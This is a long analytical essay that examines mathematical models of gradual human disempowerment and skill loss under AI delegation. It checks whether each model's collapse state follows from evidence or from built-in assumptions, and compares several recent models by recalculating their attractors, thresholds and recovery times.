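In these invented equations, s is a steady push from AI, c is how strongly a loss in one system adds to the loss in the other, and the terms −u and −v are each system's tendency to recover. If c is below 1, both losses settle at s/(1 − c). Without coupling they would settle at s, so reinforcement doubles the loss when c = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when c = 0.9. The table shows the loss in each system over time when s = 1 and both losses start at zero.

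| Coupling c | After 2 units of time | After 5 | After 10 | After 30 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10 | 30 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 17 | 191 | no limit |

(A society can't lose more than all its influence, so the equations only make sense for small losses. "No limit" means that the losses keep growing until the equations no longer apply.)

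In every row, each loss worsens the other, but the losses grow without limit only when c is at least 1. Below that, they fade completely if the push from AI stops. Early observations would not reveal which case applies, because the losses at c = 0.9 and c = 1.1 are still close after two units of time. The outcome depends on the product of the two effects' strengths, so even if a loss in the economy strongly weakens people's hold on the state, the losses stay limited as long as the effect in the other direction is weak enough.

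Jedlička is right that the brakes, −u and −v, decide the outcome. Without them, the losses would grow forever whatever the value of c. If people organise against each loss in proportion to its size, −u and −v become −(1 + k)u and −(1 + k)v, and the losses grow forever only if c is at least 1 + k. With k = 0.5, even a coupling of 1.1 leads to a limited loss of 2.5. Nobody has measured c or k for any society.

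Jedlička's other objection is that people react to forecasts. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of a technological breakthrough provokes reactions strong enough to redirect AI development, and perhaps prevent the breakthrough. In the coupled equations, a widely believed prediction of collapse might raise k. If no collapse followed, we would not know whether the model had been wrong or people had acted on its prediction.

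This is less of a problem for a conditional claim, such as that losses run away if c is at least 1 + k, than for the claim that disempowerment would be permanent, which implies that no later reaction could undo it. But Jedlička notes that a government that suppresses a revolt may come out of it stronger, and doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed.

### Assumptions that guarantee a good ending

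Optimists can build their conclusions into their models too. Many models of an economy with advanced AI take property rights as given. If people keep a fixed share of an economy that grows by 10 percent a year, their income also grows by 10 percent a year, even if no one works. But if they lose 12 percent of their remaining share each year, through fraud, new laws or the issue of new shares to others, their income shrinks by about 3 percent a year.

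The reassuring result comes from assuming that people lose none of their property rights. Those rights depend on courts, police and legislatures, which are among the institutions Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over. A model that treats property rights as fixed therefore assumes much of what is in dispute.

### When a conclusion is news

Modellers can accept that a deduction adds nothing to its premises and still argue that it can show people something they didn't know. The rules of chess are simple and determine which positions are winning, but even strong players often can't tell which ones are. Simple assumptions about people can likewise have consequences that nobody had noticed.

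This reply works if there are independent reasons to accept the assumptions and the result isn't obvious from them. Schelling's coin model meets both conditions. Mild preferences about neighbours are familiar, and a divided board isn't an obvious result when no coin is given a preference for one. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues largely meets them too, since nobody could guess its threshold elasticity of 4 from its assumptions about why people learn.

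The reply fails for the equation dh/dt = −h(h − 0.3)(h − 0.9), because the threshold is visible in the equation itself. It mostly fails for the angry dog. It partly succeeds for the influence equation, where the S-shaped term is there to produce a threshold, but it takes algebra to find that the threshold and the upper attractor merge when e reaches 1.25.

One way to apply this standard is to show people the assumptions without the result and ask what they expect to happen. If they find the assumptions reasonable but expect an outcome that does not follow from them, the model has taught them something, though they still need evidence that the assumptions hold in their own society. If they would accept some term only because it leads to collapse, the sceptics are right about that model.

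## Where the collapse state comes from in two published models

Some collapse states disappear when the modeller changes the parameter values, but a built-in attractor remains because it follows from the form of the equations. Two papers from March 2026 describe models that end in human decline, one about skill and one about government. Readers can work out by hand which terms produce the decline, and the influence equation is a good place to start.

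### Changing one term of the influence equation

With the erosion rate e at 1, the influence equation is

dh/dt = h²/(0.16 + h²) − h

It has attractors at 0 and 0.8 and a threshold at 0.2. The form of the equation guarantees the attractor at zero for any positive e, because when h is small, the first term shrinks with the square of h and erosion shrinks only in proportion to h. Erosion therefore exceeds the first term below some level of influence, which is only 0.0016 at e = 0.01.

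With the curve h/(0.4 + h), which is not S-shaped, zero becomes an attractor only when e reaches 2.5. By then there is no other attractor, so this version never has two at once.

Cell biologists know this requirement well. The review *Ultrasensitive response motifs* (Zhang, Bhattacharya and Andersen, 2013) explains that two genes that activate each other can hold a cell in either of two states, but generally only if at least one gene responds "ultrasensitively" to the other. In an ultrasensitive response, a small percentage change in the input causes a larger percentage change in the output. In the review's worked example, the cell has only one stable state when neither gene responds this way.

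Both versions of the influence curve are Hill functions of the form hⁿ/(0.4ⁿ + hⁿ), where the exponent n sets how sharply the curve bends. The table gives the results at e = 1.

| Exponent n | Threshold | Upper attractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.60 |
| 1.2 | 0.004 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

Zero is an attractor for every n above 1, yet at n = 1.2 a society would have to lose more than 99 percent of its influence before it collapsed toward zero. Anyone who warns of a trap therefore needs to justify the value of n. Biologists often can. For example, some proteins work only in pairs, and pairs form at a rate that grows with the square of the number of single molecules, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. The counterpart for influence would be a society in which people can regain influence only together with an ally who still has some. That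 may be true of coalitions in a parliament, but it is less obviously true of a journalist who exposes a scandal.

Observation might not settle the shape of the curve either. The curve 1.48h/(0.7 + h) has no S-shape, but it stays within 0.014 of the original for every h between 0.5 and 1, and its attractor at e = 1 is 0.78 instead of 0.80. A researcher who measured only societies where people still hold most of the influence could hardly tell the two apart. But if e rises to 1.3 and stays there, human influence falls to zero permanently under the original curve. Under the other curve, h falls to about 0.44 and recovers when e returns to 1.

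Adamson and Morozov (2020), in *Identifying the sources of structural sensitivity in partially specified biological models*, call this problem structural sensitivity. Varying the parameters doesn't reveal it, because that explores only a small part of the functions consistent with the same knowledge.

The other change keeps the square and adds a constant inflow b:

dh/dt = b + h²/(0.16 + h²) − h

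The inflow could represent rights that people keep even when they have little influence, such as a vote for every adult in elections where the votes are still counted. At b = 0.03, the low attractor moves from 0 to 0.04 and the threshold drops from 0.20 to 0.14. At b of about 0.042, the low attractor and the threshold merge, and above that value both disappear and every society in the model moves to a high level of influence. That critical inflow is only about 4 percent of the value at which the S-shaped term levels off.

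The protection is limited, because with b = 0.05 a low attractor returns if e goes above about 1.09. At e = 1.2, that attractor sits at about 0.06. But the loss is no longer permanent. If e rises to 1.5, influence falls to 0.04, then climbs to 0.88 without further help if lawmakers bring e back to 1. An inflow of 0.125 or more rules out a second attractor at every e. Zhang and colleagues describe the same effect in cells, where a signal that is partly on all the time weakens the response to small inputs. With enough of this background activity, the response curve still looks S-shaped but is no longer ultrasensitive.

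The permanent loss in the influence equation depends on the choice of exponent and the omission of inflow, both made without evidence. The published models contain similar choices in less obvious places.

### A model of lost skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model what happens to a skill when people can leave the work to a machine. H is human capability, D is the share of tasks that people delegate, and K is the capability of the AI. All three run from 0 to 1. When everyone behaves alike, the equations are

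dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

The Greek letters here are unrelated to those in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. In the first equation, people learn at rate α on the tasks they still do, and forget at rate β in proportion to what they delegate. The small constant ε lets someone with no skill begin to learn. In the second, delegation grows with sensitivity γ when the AI is better than people, and with strength δ because others delegate. The baseline values are α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01.

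Park and colleagues took the idea from bacteria that live inside insects. *Buchnera*, which lives in aphids, has lost about 87 percent of its ancestral genome over 200 million years or more, because its host supplies what the lost genes used to provide. The analogy illustrates dependence vividly, but it also builds in irreversibility before the model has any equations. A bacterium sealed inside an aphid has no source for a missing gene, whereas people who have lost a skill may still be able to relearn it from books, recordings and people in other countries who kept it.

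The model has an attractor at H = 1, D = 0, where people keep all their skill, as long as K is below 1. It also has one at H = 0, D = 1, where people have lost all their skill and delegate everything. Near that second state, a small disturbance in H dies out at rate β, and one in D dies out at rate γK + δ. Both rates are positive for every K, including K = 0, which represents an AI that can't do anything.

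The second equation causes this. Its factor 1 − D stops all change at full delegation, so people who have handed over everything never take anything back. If they keep a few tasks, the term δD pushes them to give those up too because everyone else has, whether or not the AI works. Since γ and δ are equal at baseline, delegation rises whenever D is greater than H − K. A society with a skill of 0.6 that has given 65 percent of its tasks to a completely useless AI therefore hands over more of them, its skill falls, and it ends with no skill and full delegation.

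Park and colleagues give a different explanation. In their account, the irreversibility comes from the multiplication in the learning term, because someone with almost no skill learns almost nothing. One can test this by deleting the factor H + ε, so that beginners learn as readily as anyone:

dH/dt = α(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The state H = 0, D = 1 is still an attractor, and the system returns to it at the same two rates, so the learning term does not keep people there.

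### How long recovery takes

The learning term does affect how fast people recover if something frees them. Suppose a government removes the AI altogether, so that D stays at 0. Skill then follows dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H), and the time to climb from 0 to 0.5 is

t = ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε = 0.01 this is about 4.6/α, or 92 time units at the baseline value of α. In their supplement, Park and colleagues give the timescale as 1/(αε), or roughly 2,000 units. That is how long it would take to go from no skill to full skill if people kept learning at their initial speed. But the factor H + ε makes learning speed up as skill grows, and the speed doubles after about 14 units.

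Their main text contradicts the larger figure. In a sensitivity analysis, they report that recovery takes 77.8 units when ε is 0.01 and 28.0 when it is 0.25. The equation gives almost the same times, 77.7 and 27.9, for a climb from H = 0.01 to H = 0.5.

They also write that a society that delegates for a decade would need "centuries of sustained AI-free practice" to recover. Whether that is right depends on the length of a time unit. If it's a month, ten years of complete delegation reduce skill from 1 to about 0.03, and getting back to one half takes about five and a half years. If it's a year, skill falls only to 0.74. Recovery can take centuries at slower rates. With the values that Park and colleagues fitted to international school test scores (α = 0.013, β = 0.004), the climb from zero to one half takes about 350 units. If a unit is a year, that is 350 years, but a decade of complete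 delegation would reduce skill by only about 4 percent.

Setting ε to zero doesn't change the result much. Park and colleagues prove that exactly zero skill would then be permanent, but skill that decays in proportion to itself never quite reaches zero. From 1 percent, skill would take 92 units of AI-free practice to return to one half, and from 0.1 percent it would take 138. Recovery time grows with the logarithm of the loss, so even a very deep loss takes only a few times longer to repair than a moderate one.

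### How much work people would have to keep

Removing the AI completely is an extreme remedy. Suppose instead that a law fixes the share p of tasks that people do themselves, so that D = 1 − p. Leaving aside ε, which is tiny, the first equation becomes

dH/dt = H[αp(1 − H) − β(1 − p)]

When H is close to zero, skill grows if αp is greater than β(1 − p), or equivalently if p is greater than β/(α + β), which is 0.375 at the baseline values. The next table shows where skill settles, this time with ε included.

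| Share of tasks that people keep | Skill in the long run |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.007 |
| 37.5% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 60% | 0.61 |
| 75% | 0.80 |

Each row has one resting level, which a society reaches from any starting point. This holds for any fixed share p between 0 and 1, because the first equation then has exactly one attractor. Skill that people lost at p = 0.2 comes back if the law changes to p = 0.6.

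Park and colleagues also recommend mandatory practice. They report that a 20 percent requirement preserves nearly twice as much skill as no rule (0.305 against 0.159 when K is 0.9), but the table is less encouraging about 20 percent. Their simulations also include a "scope" setting of 0.7, for the share of tasks an AI can take over, which appears in neither printed equation. A government would need to know how this setting enters the calculation before using the 20 percent figure. The reported equilibrium is the average of the last 20 of 200 steps, so some of the simulated societies may still have been losing skill.

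### Was the irreversibility assumed?

Park and colleagues write that the irreversibility "is not assumed but emerges mathematically". This claim is partly fair, because no line of the paper states that people can never recover, and the result takes some algebra to see. They derive the model's main predictions from three principles that few people would dispute: learning requires existing capability, learning requires practice, and disuse causes forgetting.

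But all three principles concern only the first equation, which on its own has one attractor and lets people recover. The two attractors and the permanent loss appear only with the second equation, which describes how people decide what to delegate. The assumptions that matter most are that people who have delegated everything can't take tasks back, and that pressure from others is just as strong when the AI is bad.

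To relax the first of these assumptions, we can add −rD to the second equation, so that people take back delegated tasks at some rate r, perhaps because they enjoy the work or distrust the machine. When K is 0.9, skill still stays near zero unless r exceeds about 0.29, which means that in each unit of time people would have to reclaim more than a quarter of what they had delegated. With a useless AI, a rate of about 0.12 is enough to prevent this. The model therefore suggests that if a machine does nearly everything better and everyone else uses it, occasionally taking tasks back won't rebuild a skill. That is a reasonable lesson, but it is a claim about how people choose, and evidence about forgetting can't support it.

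Park and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the paper. They write that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the thresholds or the two attractors, and they ask readers to treat the critical level of AI capability as a hypothesis.

### Where the critical level of AI comes from

Park and colleagues put that critical level at K ≈ 0.85, above which simulated societies of 100 people lose most of their skill. In the equations themselves, the skilled attractor disappears only at K = 1. They attribute the gap to random fluctuations, which push people over the threshold early.

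In the model, a society can collapse below K = 1 even without randomness. All the simulations start near H = 0.8 and D = 0.1. From exactly that point, the two equations lead to full skill if K is 0.7 and to total loss if K is 0.8. A society that starts at H = 0.95 and D = 0.02 keeps its skill even at K = 0.9. So the level of AI capability that causes collapse depends on how much people have already delegated. But once K reaches 1, every society that delegates anything ends up delegating everything. The paper's scale divides an AI's benchmark scores by those of human experts and stops at 1. GPT-4.1 was already at 0.96 in April 2025.

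Varying the parameters moved the critical level only between about 0.82 and 0.92. Park and colleagues conclude that any system combining this kind of learning with forgetting through disuse has a critical level. The fixed-share version is a counterexample, because it has the same learning and forgetting but its resting level of skill changes smoothly with p.

The paper's title alludes to the paradox of enrichment, a result that should make modellers cautious here. In 1971 the ecologist Michael Rosenzweig showed that, in a standard predator-prey model, giving the prey more food can cause violent population swings that may end in extinction. Ecologists have since found that this result depends heavily on the formula for how animals feed. *Community response to enrichment is highly sensitive to model structure* compares several feeding curves that look almost identical, and finds that the enrichment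 needed to destabilise the system differs greatly between them. According to *The role of mathematical modelling in understanding prokaryotic predation*, some formulas that take the number of predators into account remove the paradox. The same review reports that enrichment destabilises some real predator-prey systems, mostly in uniform environments such as laboratory tanks, but not others. *The Demographic-Wealth model for cliodynamics* notes that ecologists have rarely seen the effect in real ecosystems.

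A single formula led ecologists to expect a danger that turned out to exist in some places but not in most. Park and colleagues varied the numbers in their delegation equation but kept its form, so their robustness checks can't show which case applies to AI.

### A capacity that can only fall

The collapse is easier to trace in the other model. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines governments after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. AI systems that select for attention fill the news with outrage, so governments chase visible crises and neglect slow problems. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive next to AI, so officials delegate more. The experts who could have questioned the AI's recommendations leave or lose practice. In the end people still vote,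 but nobody can contest what the systems decide.

An appendix gives the rule for C, the capacity of human institutions to contest and change such recommendations. In slightly simplified notation,

C′ = C(1 − δD − αu)

C′ is next year's capacity, D is the share of decisions that governments delegate, and u is 1 in a year when capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Delegation rises as outrage grows and as capacity falls, but Sahoo gives no formula for this. The baseline values are δ = 0.08 and α = 0.09, so a government that delegates everything and never uses its own experts loses 17 percent of its remaining capacity every year. Sahoo takes these values from studies of organisations that outsourced work, privatised services or let skills lapse.

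Each year, capacity C is multiplied by a number that is at most 1, so it never rises. Delegation increases as capacity falls, so the percentage of capacity lost to delegation each year is at least as large as the year before, unless outrage subsides. A society that delegates anything therefore moves toward zero capacity.

Sahoo describes the system as bistable, with societies that start with high capacity able to keep delegation in check, but the rule can't produce bistability. At best, a society that delegates nothing and keeps its experts busy maintains its current capacity. If a war or a budget cut then halves that capacity, nothing in the rule restores it, so the high level is not an attractor.

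Sahoo's sensitivity analysis uses three pairs of values and reports, for each pair, how many years pass before capacity falls below a level from which it can't recover. Sahoo doesn't give a number for that level, so the last two columns of the table each assume one. One column sets it at 5 percent of the starting capacity and counts losses from both delegation and disuse. The other sets it at 25 percent and counts losses from delegation alone. Both assume that governments delegate everything from the start.

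| Scenario | δ | α | Years reported by Sahoo | Years to 5% | Years to 25%, delegation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow erosion | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40–50 | 58 | 46 |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15–20 | 16 | 17 |
| Fast erosion | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8–12 | 8 | 9 |

The figures in the final column fall inside all three of Sahoo's ranges, so the reported dates may well follow from a rule like this one. But they are only the time a steady percentage loss takes to reach a chosen level. With δ and α both at 0.0005, far lower than any estimate in the paper, capacity would still fall to 5 percent in about 3,000 years.

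Sahoo concludes from the three scenarios that the threshold is "not an artifact of specific parameters", that the timeline varies but the endpoint doesn't, and that this should give policymakers confidence. The claim about parameters is true, but the endpoint is the same in all three scenarios because the form of the rule allows no other. Varying the parameters therefore gives no reason for confidence in the endpoint or in the policies Sahoo bases on it.

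Those policies include protected budgets for long-term institutions, decisions that AI may not make, and barriers between the economic and political systems. A chart shows the point of no return coming after about 25 years instead of 18 with standard safeguards, and capacity recovering under the full package. The published equations cannot produce that recovery because none of them allows C to increase. The appendix lists four limitations, including using a single country's budget as evidence and treating outrage as external to the model, but it does not list the lack of any way to rebuild capacity.

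Rebuilding is easy to add. Suppose that each year governments hire and train enough people to replace a fraction ρ of the capacity that is missing:

C′ = C(1 − δD − αu) + ρ(1 − C)

If governments delegate everything and never use their experts, capacity settles at ρ/(ρ + 0.17) under the baseline values. It stays permanently above 5 percent if ρ, the share of missing capacity replaced each year, is greater than about 0.009, or just under 1 percent. With ρ at 0.05, capacity settles at 23 percent.

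Sahoo would probably object that this is too optimistic, since the paper argues that institutions under pressure won't pay for experts they rarely use, and that may be right. New experts may also need existing experts to train them. If so, the added term should be ρC(1 − C), and capacity falls to zero unless ρ exceeds 0.17. Whether government can recover therefore depends on how training relies on the people who are left, just as the result of the influence equation depended on how much a little influence can achieve. Evidence could come from agencies that lost their specialists and tried to replace them. The studies behind δ and α can't supply it, because Sahoo uses them only to measure losses.

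### How to look for a built-in attractor

System dynamics uses linked equations to simulate systems such as companies and cities. According to *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, Forrester and Senge proposed 17 tests for such models in 1980, and Sterman later reduced them to 12. One of the most useful is to set a parameter to an extreme value and check whether the result still makes sense.

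*Tests of Model Behavior that can Detect Structural Flaws* shows why matching past data is not enough. It treats a simulated epidemic as the real one and compares it with three models that contain deliberate mistakes. Models with serious mistakes could still reproduce the course of the epidemic very accurately, but extreme values helped to expose the mistakes.

A model with a built-in attractor may still be right. The equation for radioactive decay has no term that creates new atoms, so the number of atoms falls toward zero whatever the decay rate. Physicists accept this because they have good evidence that nothing replaces the atoms in a sealed sample. If a model of society fails one of the following checks, its author needs similar evidence for the term in question.

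1. Make the AI useless. In the influence equation, setting e to zero lets any society with some influence recover. In the model of Park and colleagues, setting K to zero leaves the collapse state in place, which points to the pressure to copy others.
2. For each quantity, list the terms that can raise it and see which of them still work when the quantity is zero. Sahoo's capacity has no such term at all. General knowledge in the basic model of Acemoglu and colleagues has one, human effort, but it stops when knowledge is gone.
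3. Add a small constant inflow and find out how large it must be to remove the collapse state or lift it to a tolerable level. Then ask whether schools, courts or foreign experts already provide that much. For the influence equation at e = 1, the answer was 0.042.
4. Replace each curve with others that fit the same observations about equally well. Adamson and Morozov propose a score for how much the answer changes. If a fraction q of the plausible functions makes a resting state stable, the score is 4q(1 − q). It is 0 when all the functions agree and 1 when they split evenly, and then the model gives no information about stability.
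5. Start in the collapsed state, remove the cause and time the recovery. Compare the result with the authors' own figures, and check the length of a time unit before calling anything irreversible.
6. Look for parameter values that give a good ending. Acemoglu and colleagues have them, since the trap in their basic model disappears when the elasticity of effort is below 4. If there are none, varying the parameters can change only the date of the collapse.
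7. Recalculate at least one of the published charts from the printed equations. If a curve rises and no equation can make it rise, the chart depends on an assumption that the authors haven't written down.

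## Whether different models of human decline agree

Checking a single model can show that its collapse comes from one term, but not how common such terms are in other models. Researchers published at least seven more models of human decline in 2026, and comparing them helps separate results that recur across models from results that depend on one author's choices.

Two of the models take the amount of AI use as given. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) links human thinking, the quality of the data people produce, and the AI trained on that data. *Collective attention under digital exposure* (Crokidakis, 2026) follows a population's ability to concentrate. In two others, *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) and *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), people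 rely on AI more or less as their skill changes. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026), a revision of *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression*, models people's capacity to solve unfamiliar problems. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) adds a stock of reasoning that people let AI do and could not check or redo themselves. The table also includes the model of Jolakoski and colleagues.

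| Model | State variables | Feedback | Attractors | Recovery if AI use goes back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Human cognition, data quality, AI capability | Human work improves data, and data improves AI | One | Yes |
| Crokidakis | Attention | None between people | One | Yes |
| Huang and Vishnoi | Skill, share of tasks delegated | People delegate more when AI outperforms them | Two | Yes, if something lowers delegation far enough |
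| Frigerio and colleagues | Each person's skill, share of people using AI | Lost skill favours AI, crowding discourages it | One or two | Yes, but sometimes only after AI's benefit falls well below its old level |
| Battu | Adaptive capacity | Capacity helps to rebuild itself | One or two | Not below a threshold |
| Meng | Skill, cognitive debt | Debt compounds, and calm periods encourage AI use | One for skill, none for growing debt | Skill yes, debt only if people repay fast enough |
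| Jolakoski and colleagues | Reasoning, knowledge, AI capability | Reasoning and knowledge affect each other | One, none or a cycle | Depends on the couplings |

### One equation under four names

In the model of Wu and colleagues, people hand a share u of their thinking to AI, and human cognitive capacity H changes according to

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r

People gain capacity from the thinking they still do and lose it in proportion to what they hand over. The constant r stands for outside help such as education. Two other equations describe how human work improves the shared data, how AI-written text degrades it, and how the data affects the AI's capability. Wu and colleagues distinguish regimes of enhancement, fragile equilibrium and degeneration. They write that at a critical value of u the system undergoes a transcritical bifurcation, in which two rest points meet and exchange stability.

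When u, the share of their thinking that people hand over, is fixed, all three equations are linear and the system has exactly one rest point. That point is an attractor for every u above zero, and there is no other rest point for it to exchange stability with. If every coefficient is 1 and there is no outside help, H settles at (1 − u)/u, which is 4 when people hand over a fifth of their thinking, 1 when they hand over half, and 0.25 when they hand over four fifths. If they go back from four fifths to one fifth, H returns to 4.

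The regimes in Wu and colleagues' simulations are different choices of parameters. They identify the critical u as the point where the slope of the data-quality curve changes most. The exact curve is a constant plus a multiple of 1/u, which bends most at its left end, so this method would put the threshold at the smallest u plotted. They do describe the model as conceptual and not quantitatively validated.

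Crokidakis states that the model has no tipping point. Attention recovers at rate r and declines with digital exposure T, settling at r/(r + αT), where α measures how sensitive people are to exposure. With r and α both 1, attention settles at 0.5 when T is 1 and at 0.33 when T is 2. Adding a term that makes the damage accelerate lowers the second figure to 0.28 but does not create a second attractor. Crokidakis notes that other terms could create one, but sees no clear empirical support for them, since studies mostly find gradual changes in attention. Gradual change is weaker evidence against a tipping point than it sounds, because human influence in the influence equation also declines gradually until the erosion rate reaches 1.25.

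Underneath, several of these models use the same equation for human ability S:

dS/dt = g − mS

Here g is what people gain from practice or rest and m is the rate of loss, so ability S settles at g/m. AI use lowers g in Meng's equation for skill and in the equation for average skill that Frigerio and colleagues derive. It raises m in Crokidakis's model and does both in Wu and colleagues' model. In all four, more AI use lowers ability, and ability recovers if AI use returns to its old level.

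Huang and Vishnoi use a different equation for skill, but it behaves in the same way when the share of delegated work is fixed. If people always delegate half their work, skill settles at 0.33 of its maximum with Huang and Vishnoi's default values and at about 0.41 in Park and colleagues' model. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, average skill settles at 0.5 if half the population relies on AI. If the share is 80 percent instead of half, the three figures are 0.11, 0.007 and 0.20 respectively. The models agree that heavy delegation reduces skill, but at 80 percent the highest estimate is nearly thirty times the lowest.

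### When people delegate because the AI is better

The outcome changes when delegation responds to performance. In the model of Huang and Vishnoi, people delegate more when the AI does better than they do unaided, and less when it does worse. This creates two attractors, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation.

Suppose the AI performs at 0.5 on a scale where full skill is 1, and a learner starts at 0.4. If the learner delegates 10 percent of tasks at first, practice lifts their skill past the AI's, and they gradually stop delegating. If they start at 30 percent, their skill rises a little, stalls below 0.5 and then falls toward zero. Their results improve at first because the AI does the delegated work better than they would. With a better AI, more combinations of starting skill and delegation lead to lost skill. Any learner who starts below full skill and delegates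 at all will lose their skill if the AI is good enough.

The trap depends on the AI remaining available. If someone withdrew it when skill had fallen to 0.01, skill would return to 0.5 in about 5.6 model time units. Unlike the trap in the model of Park and colleagues, this one also nearly disappears if the AI is almost useless.

*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) also describes a tipping point between reliance and competence. Where that point lies depends on how much people learned before using the tool and on how transparent the tool is, meaning how much of it they can reconstruct in their minds. Abacus experts can calculate on an imagined abacus, but satellite navigation is so opaque that it erodes competence however skilled the user. The paper classes AI as opaque and predicts that competence will collapse because many users have learned little beforehand.

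### What changes when people differ

Frigerio and colleagues model a population in which each person has their own skill level. People who work unaided earn in proportion to their skill, while AI users earn a fixed benefit minus a penalty that grows as more people use AI, because their work becomes harder to tell apart. People tend to copy whoever earns more. Unaided skill rises with practice and falls toward a floor with AI use.

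As AI spreads, skill loss makes unaided work less rewarding, but crowding makes AI less rewarding too. Skill loss creates two attractors in this model only if its effect is stronger than that of crowding. With the paper's main parameter values, and assuming everyone has the average skill, there are two attractors whenever AI's benefit is between 0.33 and 0.92, on a scale where fully skilled unaided work earns 1. This range disappears if people who rely on AI keep at least 73 percent of full skill.

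Without that simplification, the range shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96 when skills change about as fast as people switch between AI and unaided work. This is because the people who still work unaided have kept practising. As AI spreads, their skill falls much less than average skill does, so unaided work remains attractive to someone thinking of switching back. If skills change about 2.8 times as fast as people switch, the second attractor disappears.

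Park and colleagues found a gap in the same direction. Their equations gave a loss of capability 46 to 152 percent larger than their simulation of individuals did. Treating a population as one average person seems to exaggerate the danger of collapse, at least in these two cases.

Average skill can also hide how many people have become dependent on AI. Frigerio and colleagues compare three populations in which 40 percent of people use AI and average skill is about 0.6. If people often switch between using AI and not using it, nearly everyone's skill is close to the average. If they rarely switch, most people are either highly skilled or almost entirely dependent. A hospital or a court would work very differently in these societies, even though their average skill is about the same.

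### Capacity that rebuilds itself

Battu gets a trap without letting people choose how much to use AI. Adaptive capacity z, the ability to diagnose and solve unfamiliar problems, changes according to

dz/dt = ηs·z^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here s is how much people explore for themselves, which falls as AI use rises. The parameters η and ρ set how fast capacity grows and decays, and the exponent γ sets how strongly rebuilding depends on the remaining capacity. Battu requires γ to be greater than 1, arguing that rebuilding a weak capability takes mentors, institutional memory and some existing competence. Battu acknowledges that recovery is smooth if γ is below 1.

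The next table keeps Battu's benchmark values for everything except γ, for which the paper uses 2. AI intensity runs from 0 to 1.

| γ | AI intensity that removes the high state | Capacity below which withdrawing AI no longer helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.0000002 |
| 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

When γ is 1, full AI use reduces capacity from 0.96 to 0.25, and capacity recovers once that use ends. When γ is 1.2, full AI use leads to collapse, but withdrawing AI can still prevent it during the first 38 or so units of time, compared with about the first 5 when γ is 2. Battu's reasons for increasing returns are plausible, but they suggest only that γ exceeds 1, and the practical danger depends on how far above 1 it is.

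Even a reversible loss could do a lot of harm while it lasts. Battu models an organisation that must get over a barrier to move from an outdated routine to a better one, and the chance of doing so falls exponentially as capacity shrinks. With the noise level in Battu's simulation and a barrier of height 1, the fall in capacity from 0.96 to 0.25 makes such a change roughly 6,000 times rarer.

The result also depends on what the AI does for its users. If it offers competing hypotheses and leaves people to judge them, exploration and capacity both increase.

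### Debt that compounds

In Meng's model, each person decides how much reasoning to leave to AI and how much to practise. Using AI raises their output now but adds to their cognitive debt, which hurts them only when the AI fails. Each period without a failure lowers their estimate of the risk, so they use AI more. Meng takes this idea from the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that calm periods encourage borrowing until the financial system becomes fragile.

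The runaway result comes mainly from the assumption that debt grows by itself, at 10 percent per period in Meng's simulation. If people repay 0.05 more each period than they add, a debt of 0.4 shrinks to nothing, but a debt of 0.6 grows forever. If debt faded instead, as it might when an unchecked memo stops mattering once the case is closed, it would settle at a finite level even among people who add more than they repay.

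Meng's proof that debt keeps rising relative to skill also leaves out repayment, although people in the model choose to practise. At the simulation's values, people count the next period's burdens at 95 percent, and an unpaid unit of debt becomes a greater burden in present terms the longer they leave it, so someone who planned far ahead would have good reason to repay early. Meng derives people's choices from a two-period problem that fixes the value of leftover debt in advance, which hides this incentive.

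The models also disagree about who is most at risk. Huang and Vishnoi find that beginners are more fragile, and *Competitive and Complementary Tools* likewise stresses prior learning. In Meng's model, skilled people gain more from AI, use it more and lose skill faster, until they fall permanently behind those who started with less. But the model's rule for AI use doesn't imply that they fall behind, because once the two groups have equal skill, they face the same choice and use AI equally. Meng accepts that the pattern reverses if AI helps less skilled people more.

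### Decline, improvement or a cycle from the same system

In Jolakoski and colleagues' model, AI changes how strongly reasoning and knowledge sustain themselves and each other. They vary the sizes and signs of these changes because there are no long-term data to estimate them from. In the version without AI, reasoning settles at about 88 and knowledge at about 105 on a scale like that of IQ tests, where 100 is average.

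Suppose AI weakens people's reasoning with strength n and helps reasoning build knowledge with strength p, each measured against the corresponding effect without AI. If p is less than n, reasoning and knowledge both fall. If p is between n and about 1.89n, knowledge rises while reasoning falls. If p is higher than that, both rise, because the extra knowledge more than makes up for the damage to reasoning. When n = 0.5, reasoning falls by 5.8 points and knowledge by 4.1 at p = 0.25. At p = 0.7, reasoning falls by 2.1 points and knowledge rises by 3.4. At p = 1.2, reasoning rises by 2.3 points and knowledge by 12.2. The ratio 1.89 depends on the model's human parameters, not on how capable the AI is.

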